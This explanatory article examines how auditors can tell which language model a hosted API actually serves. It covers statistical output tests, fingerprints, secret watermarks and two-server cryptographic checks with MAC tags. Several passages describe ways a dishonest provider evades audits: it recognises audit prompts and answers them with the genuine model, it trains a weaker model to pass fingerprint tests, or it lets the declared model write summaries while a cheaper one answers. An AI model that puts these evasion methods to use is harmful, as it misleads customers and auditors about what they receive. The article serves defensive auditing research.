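# Can two-server verifiable computation show an outside auditor which model a cloud provider serves?

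## What has to be confirmed, and who is involved

Most companies that use a large language model send their requests to a provider, which runs the model and charges for the answers. Suppose a company pays for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion parameters (also called weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves). The company sees only the text of the answers. It would cost the provider much less to run the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, or a compressed copy of the 70-billion-parameter model with every weight rounded to eight bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as answering with a model other than the one the provider declares, and counts the compressed copy as a substitute.

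Verifiable computation is the branch of cryptography in which one party does the computing and another checks the result without redoing all the work. In the two-server version, the model and the request are each split into two random-looking pieces, and each server receives one piece of the model and one piece of the request. A secret tag accompanies the answer, so that the client notices if one server alters it. Whether an outsider could use such a protocol to check what a hosted service runs depends on what exactly has to be confirmed and who wants to confirm it.

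A provider can substitute a model without intending to cheat. Cai and colleagues mention load balancing, where a busy service passes requests to a less busy variant. Nobody outside the large providers can say how often they do this, but there are some figures for resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. (An API, or application programming interface, is how a customer's software sends requests to a service.) Of the 24 endpoints they tested at three such services, eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to chosen prompts with the answers of known models, and three more were unusually distant from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about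 37% through the resellers.

A gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance, but it does not identify the model that answered. Zhang and colleagues treat even a fingerprint match as support rather than proof. They also picked three popular services out of the 17 they had found, so the failure rate cannot be generalized to all resellers, let alone to the large clouds.

### What "the declared model" means

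The same model name can refer to different models over time. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" went to a preview model in April 2026. From 31 July, they went to a model of the same size and design, for which DeepSeek had redone the last stage of training. From 10 September, DeepSeek routed the old name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. DeepSeek announced every change, so this is not deception, but a customer who looked only at the name in the request would have used three models in five months without noticing. An auditor who wants to test "deepseek-v4-flash" therefore has to specify which of these models to test.

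Confirming the weights is not enough either, because a host can load exactly the right file and still serve something noticeably worse. The developer of the Kimi models publishes its weights, and other companies host them. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the developer reports frequent complaints about odd benchmark scores. It traced a significant portion of them to wrong decoding settings, which govern how the service picks each next word from the probabilities that the model computes. "Temperature" makes unlikely words more or less probable, and "top-p" excludes the least likely ones. The developer's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. The developer also found subtler differences between its own API and those of other hosts, which it calls widespread.

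So the declared model has to mean the exact weights and the serving settings, including numerical precision. One way to make a later swap of the weights detectable is to publish a commitment, a short value that ties the publisher to those weights without revealing them. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the model owner publishes a commitment before any audit begins.

Cai and colleagues turn the honest case into a formula. Write $P_{spec}(y|x)$ for the probability that the declared model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ for the probability that the service gives it. The provider is honest if

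$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$$

for every prompt $x$ that users might send. The words "every prompt" carry much of the difficulty.

### The parties

The client sends a request and wants the answer. The model owner supplies the weights, and the cloud provider runs the machines. The outside auditor wants evidence about which model answers ordinary requests, but neither sends those requests nor runs the service. A regulator, a consumer group or a customer's insurer could be the auditor.

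In ordinary hosted AI, some of these parties are the same. DeepSeek trains the models that it serves through its own API, so it is both owner and provider, and it controls every machine involved. Kimi's weights are published, so other companies can host the model, and its owner would also like to know what those hosts are running. Resellers add a further party. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes relays, services that put one API in front of many models and providers and choose the route for each request. Even if a cloud company runs the right model correctly, the relay's customers might never reach it.

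Two-server protocols assume a different set of parties. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Silent Guardians*, designed one for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no comparisons and are far simpler than language models. In their example, a hospital owns a diagnostic tree and a patient wants a diagnosis. The hospital encrypts the tree, places it with two independent cloud companies (they suggest AWS and Azure) and can then go offline. The patient sends an encoded health record to both clouds, gets one message back from each and combines the two.

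| Arrangement | Model owner | Who computes the answer | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own API | DeepSeek, for example | the same company | paying customer |
| Published weights on another host | Kimi's developer, for example | the hosting company | paying customer |
| Reseller or relay | a known developer, if the advertisement is true | whichever provider the reseller picks | paying customer |
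| Two-server protocol | a hospital | two clouds that do not communicate | a patient |

Two-server protocols are designed to hide the client's data and the owner's model from the clouds that do the computing. Versions with tags also let the client detect when a cloud tampers with the answer.

There is no outside auditor in Li and Zhang's design. Nor does it allow for a hospital that uploads the wrong tree.

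### Shares, and two ways to misbehave

The data is hidden by secret sharing, which needs only addition. In a small example, numbers run from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0, much as a clock starts again after 12. To share the number 37, we pick a random number in that range, say 82, and give it to server 0. Server 1 gets 55, because 82 + 55 = 137, which wraps around to 37. The two shares together determine the secret, but either one alone reveals nothing about it. The 82 that server 0 sees fits every secret equally well, since server 1's share would be 56 if the secret were 38, 57 if it were 39, and so on. Real protocols wrap around at a far larger number, about 300 digits long in the schemes that Li and Zhang discuss. They also subtract one share from the other instead of adding, so server 0 would hold 18 in this example (55 − 18 = 37), but the secret is hidden in the same way.

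The servers can calculate with shares they do not understand. Let a second secret, 20, have the shares 64 and 56. Server 0 adds its two numbers and gets 146, which wraps to 46. Server 1 adds 55 and 56 and gets 111, which wraps to 11. The client puts 46 and 11 together and has 57, the sum of 37 and 20, though neither server ever saw any of those three values. Multiplying two secrets is harder. If the shares are $a_0, a_1$ and $b_0, b_1$, the product is

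$$(a_0 + a_1)(b_0 + b_1) = a_0b_0 + a_0b_1 + a_1b_0 + a_1b_1,$$

and each of the two middle terms needs one number from each server. Many protocols have the servers exchange messages at this point. Li and Zhang avoid the exchange with homomorphic secret sharing, in which each server computes alone on encoded inputs and obtains a share of the result.

Cryptographers sort the parties by how badly they might behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the data it handles. Random-looking shares are enough to protect against a semi-honest server. A malicious party may deviate in any way. Suppose server 1 in the example returns 12 instead of 11. The client now gets 58 and cannot tell that it is wrong. Server 1 still does not know the true sum, but it has shifted the result by exactly the amount it chose. The tag is there to catch such changes. It is the product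 of the answer and a secret number known only to the client. A server that shifts the answer would have to shift the tag to match, and without the secret number it can only guess by how much.

Li and Zhang allow a server to be malicious, provided that the two servers do not collude. They assume that the model provider, the hospital in their example, is semi-honest, meaning it uploads the tree it is supposed to upload. This is reasonable for a hospital with its own diagnostic tool, since it gains nothing by uploading the wrong tree. But when a company pays for a 70-billion-parameter model, the party under suspicion is the one that loads the weights, so the auditor needs to test what Li and Zhang assume.

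### One sentence, three claims

"The provider serves the declared model" sounds like a single statement. For a service built on a two-server protocol it contains three, and each can fail without the others:

1. The servers carried out the computation on the shares correctly.
2. The shares encode the declared model.
3. Live traffic, meaning the requests that ordinary users send, goes through the checked computation.

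A model with a single weight is enough to show the difference between them. Suppose the declared weight is 7, and the model answers a request by multiplying it by the weight. The provider, which here also owns the model, instead uses a cheaper model with weight 5 and splits the 5 into the shares 41 and 64. A client sends the request 6. (A real protocol would hide the request as well.) Server 0 computes 41 × 6 = 246, which wraps to 46. Server 1 computes 64 × 6 = 384, which wraps to 84. The client adds 46 and 84 to get 130, which wraps to the answer 30. The tag matches because both servers followed the protocol.

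The declared model would have answered 42. The computation on the shares was correct, so claim 1 is true, but the shares never encoded the declared model. Meanwhile, the provider sends all its other customers' requests to an ordinary machine that runs whichever model is cheapest at the time, without shares or tags. Claims 2 and 3 are therefore both false, even though the client's answer passed its check. Anyone could spot the error by hand if the model had a single public weight, but nobody outside the company can work out the correct answer when the model has 70 billion secret weights.

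Separate treatment of live traffic is a practical concern because services already route requests by their content. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that automated checks run on every request to the company's Fable models. In Anthropic's apps, a request that trips a check in areas such as offensive cybersecurity may get its answer from a less capable Opus model. The app labels that answer with the model that wrote it. API requests are not switched unless the customer sets this up. Because Anthropic discloses this routing, it shouldn't be called model substitution, but the disclosure was a choice. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 gave weaker help with some AI research when it came out in June 2026, without notice to users, and Anthropic made the limits visible only after researchers and developers objected.

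A dishonest provider could use the same kind of machinery. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely audit questions, for instance from a well-known benchmark, answers those with the genuine model and gives everyone else a cheaper one. A provider could also mix at random, sending each request to the declared model with probability $p$ and to the substitute otherwise. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* similarly distinguishes between full substitution, where one substitute answers every audited request to a relay, and mixed routing, where only some customers' requests go to the advertised model. Claim 3 is therefore a matter of degree. Guo and colleagues call a server α-dishonest if its answers depart from the declared model on at least a fraction α of requests, and assume that a cheating server does so on at least 10% of them, because cheating less would hardly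 be profitable.

Each claim also needs someone who can check it. In the hospital example, the patient can check the computation on the shares because the patient holds the secret number behind the tag. An auditor does not hold that number, and would have to take the patient's word or find other evidence. The encoding of the model is harder to check because only the hospital knows what it shared. To protect the model from theft, the scheme hides the tree from the patient and shows each cloud only random-looking numbers.

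Only the party that routes live requests sees where all of them go, while an auditor sees what happens to its own. Guo and colleagues have their auditor pose as an ordinary customer and demand proof only after the answer arrives. They assume the provider cannot tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's, and the method works as long as that holds.

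## Telling which model an API runs from its outputs alone

In the simplest audit, which needs no shares or tags, the auditor opens an account, sends some requests and checks whether the answers look like the declared model's. This can cost a few cents, and the provider doesn't have to cooperate. It works well against crude substitution, such as a host that answers every request with an unrelated small model, but much less well against a host that serves the previous release to one customer in ten. Auditors look for cryptographic methods because of this weakness.

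Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer the same prompt differently. The auditor therefore has to compare distributions of answers. The null hypothesis $H_0$ of this statistical test is the honesty condition, that $P_{actual}$ equals $P_{spec}$ for every prompt. The alternative is that the two distributions differ for at least one prompt.

The auditor collects answers, computes a number that should be small under $H_0$, and flags the endpoint if the number exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is when the test flags an honest host, and a miss is when it passes a dishonest one. The test's power is the probability that it flags a host that substitutes another model. Power means little without the false-alarm rate, because a test that flags every host has perfect power. A dishonest host may pass because the auditor asked too few questions,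 so a pass does not prove that the host is honest.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, set the problem up this way, and later authors often build on their test or compare their own with it. The test takes answers from the API and from a reference copy of the model, and measures how far apart the two sets are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(a,b)$ be the number of positions at which texts $a$ and $b$ have the same token, a token being a word or a piece of one. With $y, y'$ for answers from the API and $r, r'$ for answers from the reference copy,

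$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(r,r')] - 2E[k(y,r)].$$

If the same model generated both the API answers and the reference answers, an API answer resembles a reference answer as much as it resembles another API answer, and the similarity terms cancel.

### Compressed copies, greedy outputs and log probabilities

In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from the text of a compressed copy. The classifiers were about 50% accurate, which is close to chance.

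Removing the randomness from sampling does not reliably make outputs match across providers. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, yet Cai and colleagues never got a match when they compared greedy outputs from different providers of the same model. Processors round at every step, and the order in which they add numbers depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the batch. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from there. One-word answers are more consistent. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for such answers at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. About 90% of the questions always got the same answer from a given provider, and about 85% did when Bruckner pooled the providers.

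Some APIs return the logarithms of the model's highest next-token probabilities. These log probabilities carry much more information than text. They vary slightly from request to request, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that those of a single token are enough to reveal a change as small as one step of further training. The method compares an endpoint with its own past outputs, so it would detect a host that switched models but not one that had run the wrong model from the start.

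The larger weakness is that the provider decides whether to return log probabilities. Many APIs return only text, and a dishonest host can do the same. In the first version of their paper, Cai and colleagues considered log probabilities the stronger evidence where an auditor could get them. In the later version, presented at NeurIPS 2025, they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", conclude that ordinary numerical variation in production makes log-probability tests unreliable too, and recommend trusted hardware. That verdict now looks too harsh for blatant swaps, which newer tests detect with a few hundred text-only requests.

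### Honest variation between deployments

Honest hosts run the same model with different temperatures, top-p values, repetition penalties and system prompts (standing instructions added to every request). If a host declared all these settings, the auditor could test for that exact configuration. Few hosts declare them all, so the auditor has to allow for a set $\mathcal{C}$ of legitimate configurations, and $H_0$ becomes the hypothesis that at least one configuration in $\mathcal{C}$ produced the answers.

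Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this situation. It needs nothing from the API except text, but the auditor must have the declared model's weights and run a copy locally. The auditor puts each returned answer through the local copy, which yields a probability for every token. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For an answer of $L$ tokens and a temperature $T$, the score is

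$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}},$$

where $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the declared model would produce at that position. An answer that the declared model wrote at temperature $T$ should score near 0.

The auditor doesn't know the host's temperature, so picks the $T$ that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This corrects for an honest change of temperature, which shifts the whole batch together. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3, since another model's answer may contain words that remain surprising at any temperature.

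If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, 200 honest answers would contain about 0.3 of these on average. The threshold has to be higher because a repetition penalty or an added system prompt isn't just a change of temperature. Mei and colleagues generated answers under 16 to 19 configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the largest of these counts as the threshold. For Qwen3.8-27B, a model with published weights, the threshold was five answers in 200 when they sent requests the way an ordinary user would.

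They then audited 26 real endpoints that they had reason to think were honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. The result depends heavily on what $\mathcal{C}$ includes. When they left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. They excluded from the 26 an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, which failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) also warns that added system prompts can cause text-based tests to flag honest providers.

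Mei and colleagues include versions with weights rounded to eight or four bits among the configurations they accept as legitimate, so the test is designed to accept a compressed copy. Three endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B at four-bit precision passed almost every audit. A host that compressed the model without saying so, which Cai and colleagues would call substitution, could expect to pass as well.

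Bruckner's fingerprints require only text from the endpoint and a trusted deployment of the same model to compare it with, not the weights. They rely on language models being bad at choosing randomly. Asked thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner used ten such questions in four languages and measured the distance between two models' answer distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. With all 40 combinations of question and language, or about 600 one-word answers, the threshold that equalised the two error rates rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations and about 120 answers, both rates rose to 10.6%.

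Those error rates are too high to support an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints substituted another model, an auditor with a 7.3% error rate in each direction would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 honest ones. The rates are also optimistic, because Bruckner's genuine cases compared two halves of the same batch of answers. When the reference came from a different provider of the same model, the chance that a genuine pair looked closer than a pair of different models fell from 97% to 88%. Of 34 pairs of providers offering nominally the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner cannot tell which of the ten are false alarms.

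### Partial substitution

Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test loses power as the substitute model answers a smaller share of requests. Let $P$ be the declared model's distribution and $Q$ the substitute's. If the substitute answers a fraction $\rho$ of requests, the host serves $(1-\rho)P + \rho Q$, which differs from $P$ by $\rho(Q-P)$. The MMD, a distance between distributions, is therefore $\rho$ times its value under full substitution, and its square is $\rho^2$ times as large. At 10% substitution, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is only 1% of its value under full substitution, while the sampling noise is about as large as before.

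Mei and colleagues avoid this loss by looking for individual odd answers. At 10% substitution, a batch of 200 contains about 20 answers from the substitute, and six answers scoring above 3 are enough to flag the host. With the same tolerance for honest variation and the same 200 requests, the MMD test never detected 10% substitution. They adapted the MMD test themselves, so this isn't a neutral comparison, but the result is in the direction the formula predicts.

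The following table shows how often API-TAIL, using 200 ordinary user requests, flagged a host that declared it was serving Qwen3.8-27B. Mei and colleagues made the mixtures themselves by combining real API answers from the substitute model with locally generated answers from the declared model.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
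| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (same family, different design) | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller, same family) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), independent host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are nominally the same model. At 10% substitution, API-TAIL detected it in most audits of one host and essentially never in audits of the other. Doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate to 93% for the first host and left it at zero for the second. How a host runs the substitute therefore matters as much as which substitute it is. The previous release is also the most natural substitute for a careful host, since it is already on the machines and customers are unlikely to notice.

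Bruckner tested only impostor models that answered every request, so the 7.3% error rate doesn't apply to a host that mixes models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* describes another fingerprint test, which uses five questions and 250 requests. The test also estimates the share of requests answered by a substitute model, but it can reject a host for an honest configuration change too.

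### Hosts that recognise an audit

None of these tests can catch a host that spots the audit and uses the declared model only for that.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to make the audit look like normal use by sending each natural prompt only once. They rank the API's answer among many answers that a local copy of the claimed model gives to the same prompt. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Mei and colleagues also send natural prompts once each. Bruckner relies on the endless ways to ask for a random colour, so that a host cannot simply keep a list of known audit questions. That is plausible, but Bruckner leaves testing reworded questions to future work. An account that sends a hundred one-word questions in four languages would also stand out unless the auditor mixed them with other requests.

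A host might instead imitate the declared model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, a method that further trains a weaker model until it passes fingerprint audits as a stronger one. Bruckner replies that a substitute that could match the declared model on arbitrary everyday questions would be nearly as good as that model. But the host needs to match it only on the kinds of question auditors ask, and it can learn those from a published fingerprint test.

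A signal that depends on a secret the provider doesn't have would be harder to imitate. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put such a signal in reasoning summaries, the short explanations that some services show alongside an answer. For each declared model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts the chosen tokens and compares the count with what is normal for the declared model. The provider has to agree to this beforehand and run the add-on without being able to copy it. After that, the auditor needs only the text of the summary.

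This check is much more accurate than the tests without a secret, and the auditor needs only one summary to reach a verdict. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest summaries, the auditor caught on average 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on code. Half of the summaries tested came from the substitute, which was always a model of a different family or size. All the models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Compression was harder to catch in the smallest model, whose eight-bit copy failed the check only 11% of the time on mathematics and 4% on code.

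Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested attacks on their own method. A bilingual rewrite, which replaces many of the words, cut the detection rate on mathematics to 79% on average and to 57% for the hardest pair of models. When they trained the substitute model on genuine watermarked summaries, up to 63% of the resulting fakes passed the check. A dishonest host may not need either attack, because the check covers only the summary. The host can have the declared model write the summary and a cheaper model write the answer.

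### How often auditors have found substitution

Measured failure rates vary widely. According to Bruckner, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers that did not fit the published weights. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of 24 shadow API endpoints failed. A vendor's brief, BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), found signs of substitution at 10 of 171 reseller endpoints over two weeks in April 2026, and at only 2 of 149 under a stricter rule that required repeated observations. The studies used different tests on different kinds of endpoint, so their figures cannot be combined into a market-wide rate.

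Chance alone cannot explain the shadow-API result. When Zhang and colleagues ran their fingerprint test on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average. Some individual matches are hard to believe, though. On two services, the test matched "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, yet the services' "GPT-5" scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly score that high. More likely, the test identified the wrong model, or the weaker model answered only some of the requests.

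Gemini-2.5-flash, by contrast, passed the fingerprint test on all three services even though its accuracy on medical questions had collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, the resellers served the right weights with the wrong settings, and a test of identity alone would not have detected the problem.

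Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers on answers from official APIs and applied them to ten commercial gateways. The classifiers labelled 97% of official GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. The rate was 13% for one gateway, 35% for another and the same 97% for a third. Gaps this large suggest substitution, but the classifiers also use features such as answer length and formatting, which a gateway could change by editing the prompt.

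In the most recent measurements, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, using factual questions that the official models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave answers that differed significantly from the official ones for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the difference between the price groups could be luck ($p = 0.07$). In a repeat of the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven changed from significantly different to not, or the reverse. Relays can change their routing from week to week, and borderline results can change by chance, so a single audit is weak evidence of what a relay will serve next month.

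Wu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all use the official API as their reference. Their methods can show that a reseller departs from OpenAI's API, but not that OpenAI's API runs the model OpenAI declares. If the weights are published, the auditor can run an independent reference copy. Otherwise, the only reference comes from the company under audit, and the auditor can only check the company's service against itself unless the company commits to its weights and proves that it used them.

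## How a secret tag exposes one cheating server

Audits based on outputs have to allow for chance, because honest copies of the same model give different answers. The servers in a two-server protocol calculate with whole numbers that wrap around, so the same steps on the same inputs always give the same result. The client can therefore check a single answer exactly, using one multiplication.

Let the numbers wrap around at a prime $p$. The client picks a secret number $A$ at random from 0 to $p-1$. This is the MAC key (MAC stands for message authentication code, a standard way to detect changes to data). At the end of the computation, server 0 holds $y_0$ and $w_0$, and server 1 holds $y_1$ and $w_1$. If both followed the protocol,

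$$y = y_1 - y_0, \qquad w = w_1 - w_0, \qquad w = A \cdot y,$$

where $y$ is the answer and $w$ is its tag. The client collects the four numbers, does the two subtractions and accepts $y$ if $A \cdot y = w$.

Suppose server 0 alters its numbers, so that the client gets $y + d$ instead of $y$ and $w + g$ instead of $w$. The client accepts if $A(y + d) = w + g$. Since $Ay = w$, this comes down to

$$A \cdot d = g.$$

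A server that shifts the answer by a nonzero $d$ therefore has to shift the tag by exactly $A \cdot d$. If it shifts the tag by $g$, it passes the check only if the key $A$ equals $g/d$. There are $p$ possible keys, so a server that knows nothing about $A$ succeeds with probability $1/p$. Knowing only the correct answer $y$ doesn't help, because $y$ cancels out of the equation. A server that knew both $y$ and the tag $w$ could compute $A = w/y$, so neither server may see the full tag while the key is in use.

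Take $p = 101$ and $A = 13$. Server 0 holds 40 and 20, and server 1 holds 47 and 10. The client computes $y = 47 - 40 = 7$ and $w = 10 - 20 = -10$, which is 91 modulo 101. Since 13 × 7 = 91, the client accepts.

Now server 0 tries to change the answer to 9. It can do so by changing its 40 to 38, since 47 − 38 = 9. But the tag of 9 is 13 × 9 = 117, which wraps to 16, so server 0 would also have to lower its second number by 2 × 13 = 26, from 20 to −6, which wraps to 95. Server 0 has to subtract $2A$ but does not have $A$, and as $A$ runs from 0 to 100, $2A$ takes each of the 101 possible values exactly once. Its 20 reveals nothing about $A$, because it is a random share, equally likely under every key.

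| Server 0 returns | Answer | Tag | 13 × answer | Client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 (honest) | 7 | 91 | 91 | accepts |
| 38 and 20 (tag left alone) | 9 | 91 | 16 | rejects |
| 38 and 81 (guesses that $A$ is 20) | 9 | 30 | 16 | rejects |
| 38 and 95 (guesses that $A$ is 13) | 9 | 16 | 16 | accepts |

With 101 possible keys, about one guess in a hundred works. If the client kept the same key after a rejection, the server could rule out one key per attempt. Real protocols use far larger numbers. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses $p = 2^{61} - 1$, which gives a single guess about a 1 in 2.3 billion billion chance of being right.

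The check relies on $p$ being prime. If numbers wrapped around at 100, a server could shift the answer by 50 and leave the tag unchanged. The tag should then move by $50A$, but this wraps to 0 whenever $A$ is even, so the server would go undetected half the time. *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (2020) explains that some nonzero numbers have no inverse in such arithmetic, so the division $g/d$ no longer picks out a single key. This is a problem in practice because ordinary processors wrap around at $2^{64}$, where a shift of $2^{63}$ also goes undetected half the time. Designers either use arithmetic modulo a prime, which is slower, or carry extra bits through the computation to make guessing hard again.

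### Carrying the tag through a computation

Nobody can tag the answer before it is computed, so the servers start from tagged inputs and update the tags as they go. Addition is easy because $Ax + Az = A(x + z)$. Each server adds its two shares of the values and, separately, its two shares of the tags. Multiplying by a public number works the same way.

Multiplying two secret values is harder. The product of their tags is $A^2xz$ rather than $Axz$, and the servers cannot multiply shares on their own in any case. The usual solution is a Beaver triple: three secret numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $a$ and $b$ are random and $c = ab$. The servers receive tagged shares of all three before the computation starts. To multiply $x$ by $z$, they reveal to each other the differences $e = x - a$ and $f = z - b$. These give nothing away, because $a$ and $b$ are random and the servers use each triple only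 once. Then

$$xz = (a + e)(b + f) = c + eb + fa + ef.$$

Since $e$ and $f$ are now public, the right-hand side contains only additions and multiplications by public numbers, and the tags survive those.

For example, suppose the model has the single weight 7 and the request is 6, again with numbers that wrap around at 101. The triple is 30, 50 and 86 (30 × 50 = 1,500, which wraps to 86). The servers reveal 7 − 30, which wraps to 78, and 6 − 50, which wraps to 57. They then have shares of 86 + 78 × 50 + 57 × 30 + 78 × 57 = 10,142, which wraps to 42, the right answer.

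If the third number of the triple were 87 instead of 86, the result would be 43, and its tag would match. Xue and colleagues note that a valid tag on a wrong triple does not make the triple correct. Tags detect changes to a value after someone has tagged it, but they don't protect against a mistake or a lie in the material the servers start from. It therefore matters a great deal who prepares the triples.

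### A key that neither server knows

Many protocols use the tagging scheme from SPDZ, which Damgård, Pastro and colleagues presented in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* in 2012. Earlier protocols tagged every share under every participant's own key, so the number of tags grew with the square of the number of participants. SPDZ tags the secret value itself, under one global key.

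SPDZ has no separate client to keep that key. The parties that compute also check one another, which looks impossible at first: a party that knows $A$ can forge tags, and if no party knows it, none can check them. The solution is to share $A$ as well. In the running example, server 0 could hold $A_0 = 50$ and server 1 could hold $A_1 = 63$, since 63 − 50 = 13. To check a revealed value $y$, each server subtracts its share of the key times $y$ from its share of the tag. The tag is right exactly when the two results agree:

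$$w_1 - A_1y = w_0 - A_0y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w_1 - w_0 = (A_1 - A_0)\,y.$$

For $y = 7$, server 0 gets 20 − 350 and server 1 gets 10 − 441. Both wrap to 74. If server 0 had claimed the value was 9, server 1 would get 49, while server 0's own calculation would give 75. Server 0 is off by 26, as before, and can't correct for it without knowing 13. But it could copy server 1's 49 if it saw that number first, so both servers commit to their results before either reveals one. In the original SPDZ, the parties commit to their parts of the tags and only then reveal $A$, when it is too late to use it for a forgery. Xue and colleagues describe the version above, which never reveals the key.

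Every multiplication reveals two values, so a large computation has many values to check. SPDZ delays the check until just before the output. The parties then multiply each revealed value by a random coefficient, add up the results, and check the tag of the sum. They must choose the coefficients after the values are fixed. With a plain sum, a server could raise one value by 5 and lower another by 5 without changing the sum or its tag. With random coefficients, a wrong value passes the check only if the server guesses the key or its errors happen to cancel, and Xue and colleagues put the probability of that below $2/p$.

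That is small for one batch but less reassuring for a service that runs billions. After $2^{32}$ batches, the bound for one key would be about $2^{-28}$, or one in 270 million. Xue and colleagues use three independent keys, so every value has three tags, which lowers the bound to about $2^{-148}$.

A failed check shows that somebody cheated but not who. In the example with the client's key, the client sees only that 9 and 91 don't fit together, and server 1 could have caused the same mismatch by raising its 47 to 49. Damgård and colleagues have the parties abort without naming the cheater. They say that identifying the cheater is possible, but that they don't know how to do it without losing the protocol's efficiency with many parties. An auditor would need more than a rejected answer as evidence against a particular cloud company.

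Who holds the key also determines who learns that a check has failed. With a shared key, the two servers do the checking, so a client who takes no part in the computation depends on the honest server to report a failure. The patient in Li and Zhang's protocol holds $A$ and needs no such report. However, the clouds in that protocol exchange no messages, so they need a different way to produce the tag.

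### From multiplication to neural networks

A neural network's work is mostly additions and multiplications, but it also includes other steps. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. ReLU requires a comparison, and comparing secret numbers using only additions and multiplications takes many rounds of messages. *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that uses function secret sharing (FSS) to keep such steps secure against a malicious server. FSS splits a function into two keys, one for each server. Neither key alone reveals the function, but each server can apply its key to a public input to get a share of the function's value.

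FSS needs a public input, but the input to a ReLU is secret. Xue and colleagues explain that systems of this type solve this by masking the input. Before the computation, a third party called the dealer picks a random mask $r$ for each ReLU and gives the servers shares of it. When the servers reach a ReLU with secret input $x$, they reveal $x + r$, which is as random as the mask. The dealer has already prepared keys for a function that subtracts $r$ and then applies ReLU.

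A table shows why this works. Numbers again wrap around at 101, with 51 to 100 standing for −50 to −1. The secret is 7 and the mask is 82, so the servers reveal 89. In this example, the dealer has already written a table with rows numbered 0 to 100, where row $c$ contains $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - 82)$. Row 89 contains ReLU(7), which is 7. The dealer has split every entry into two shares and given each server a table of shares. Each server reads row 89 of its own table and gets a share of the result without learning the result itself.

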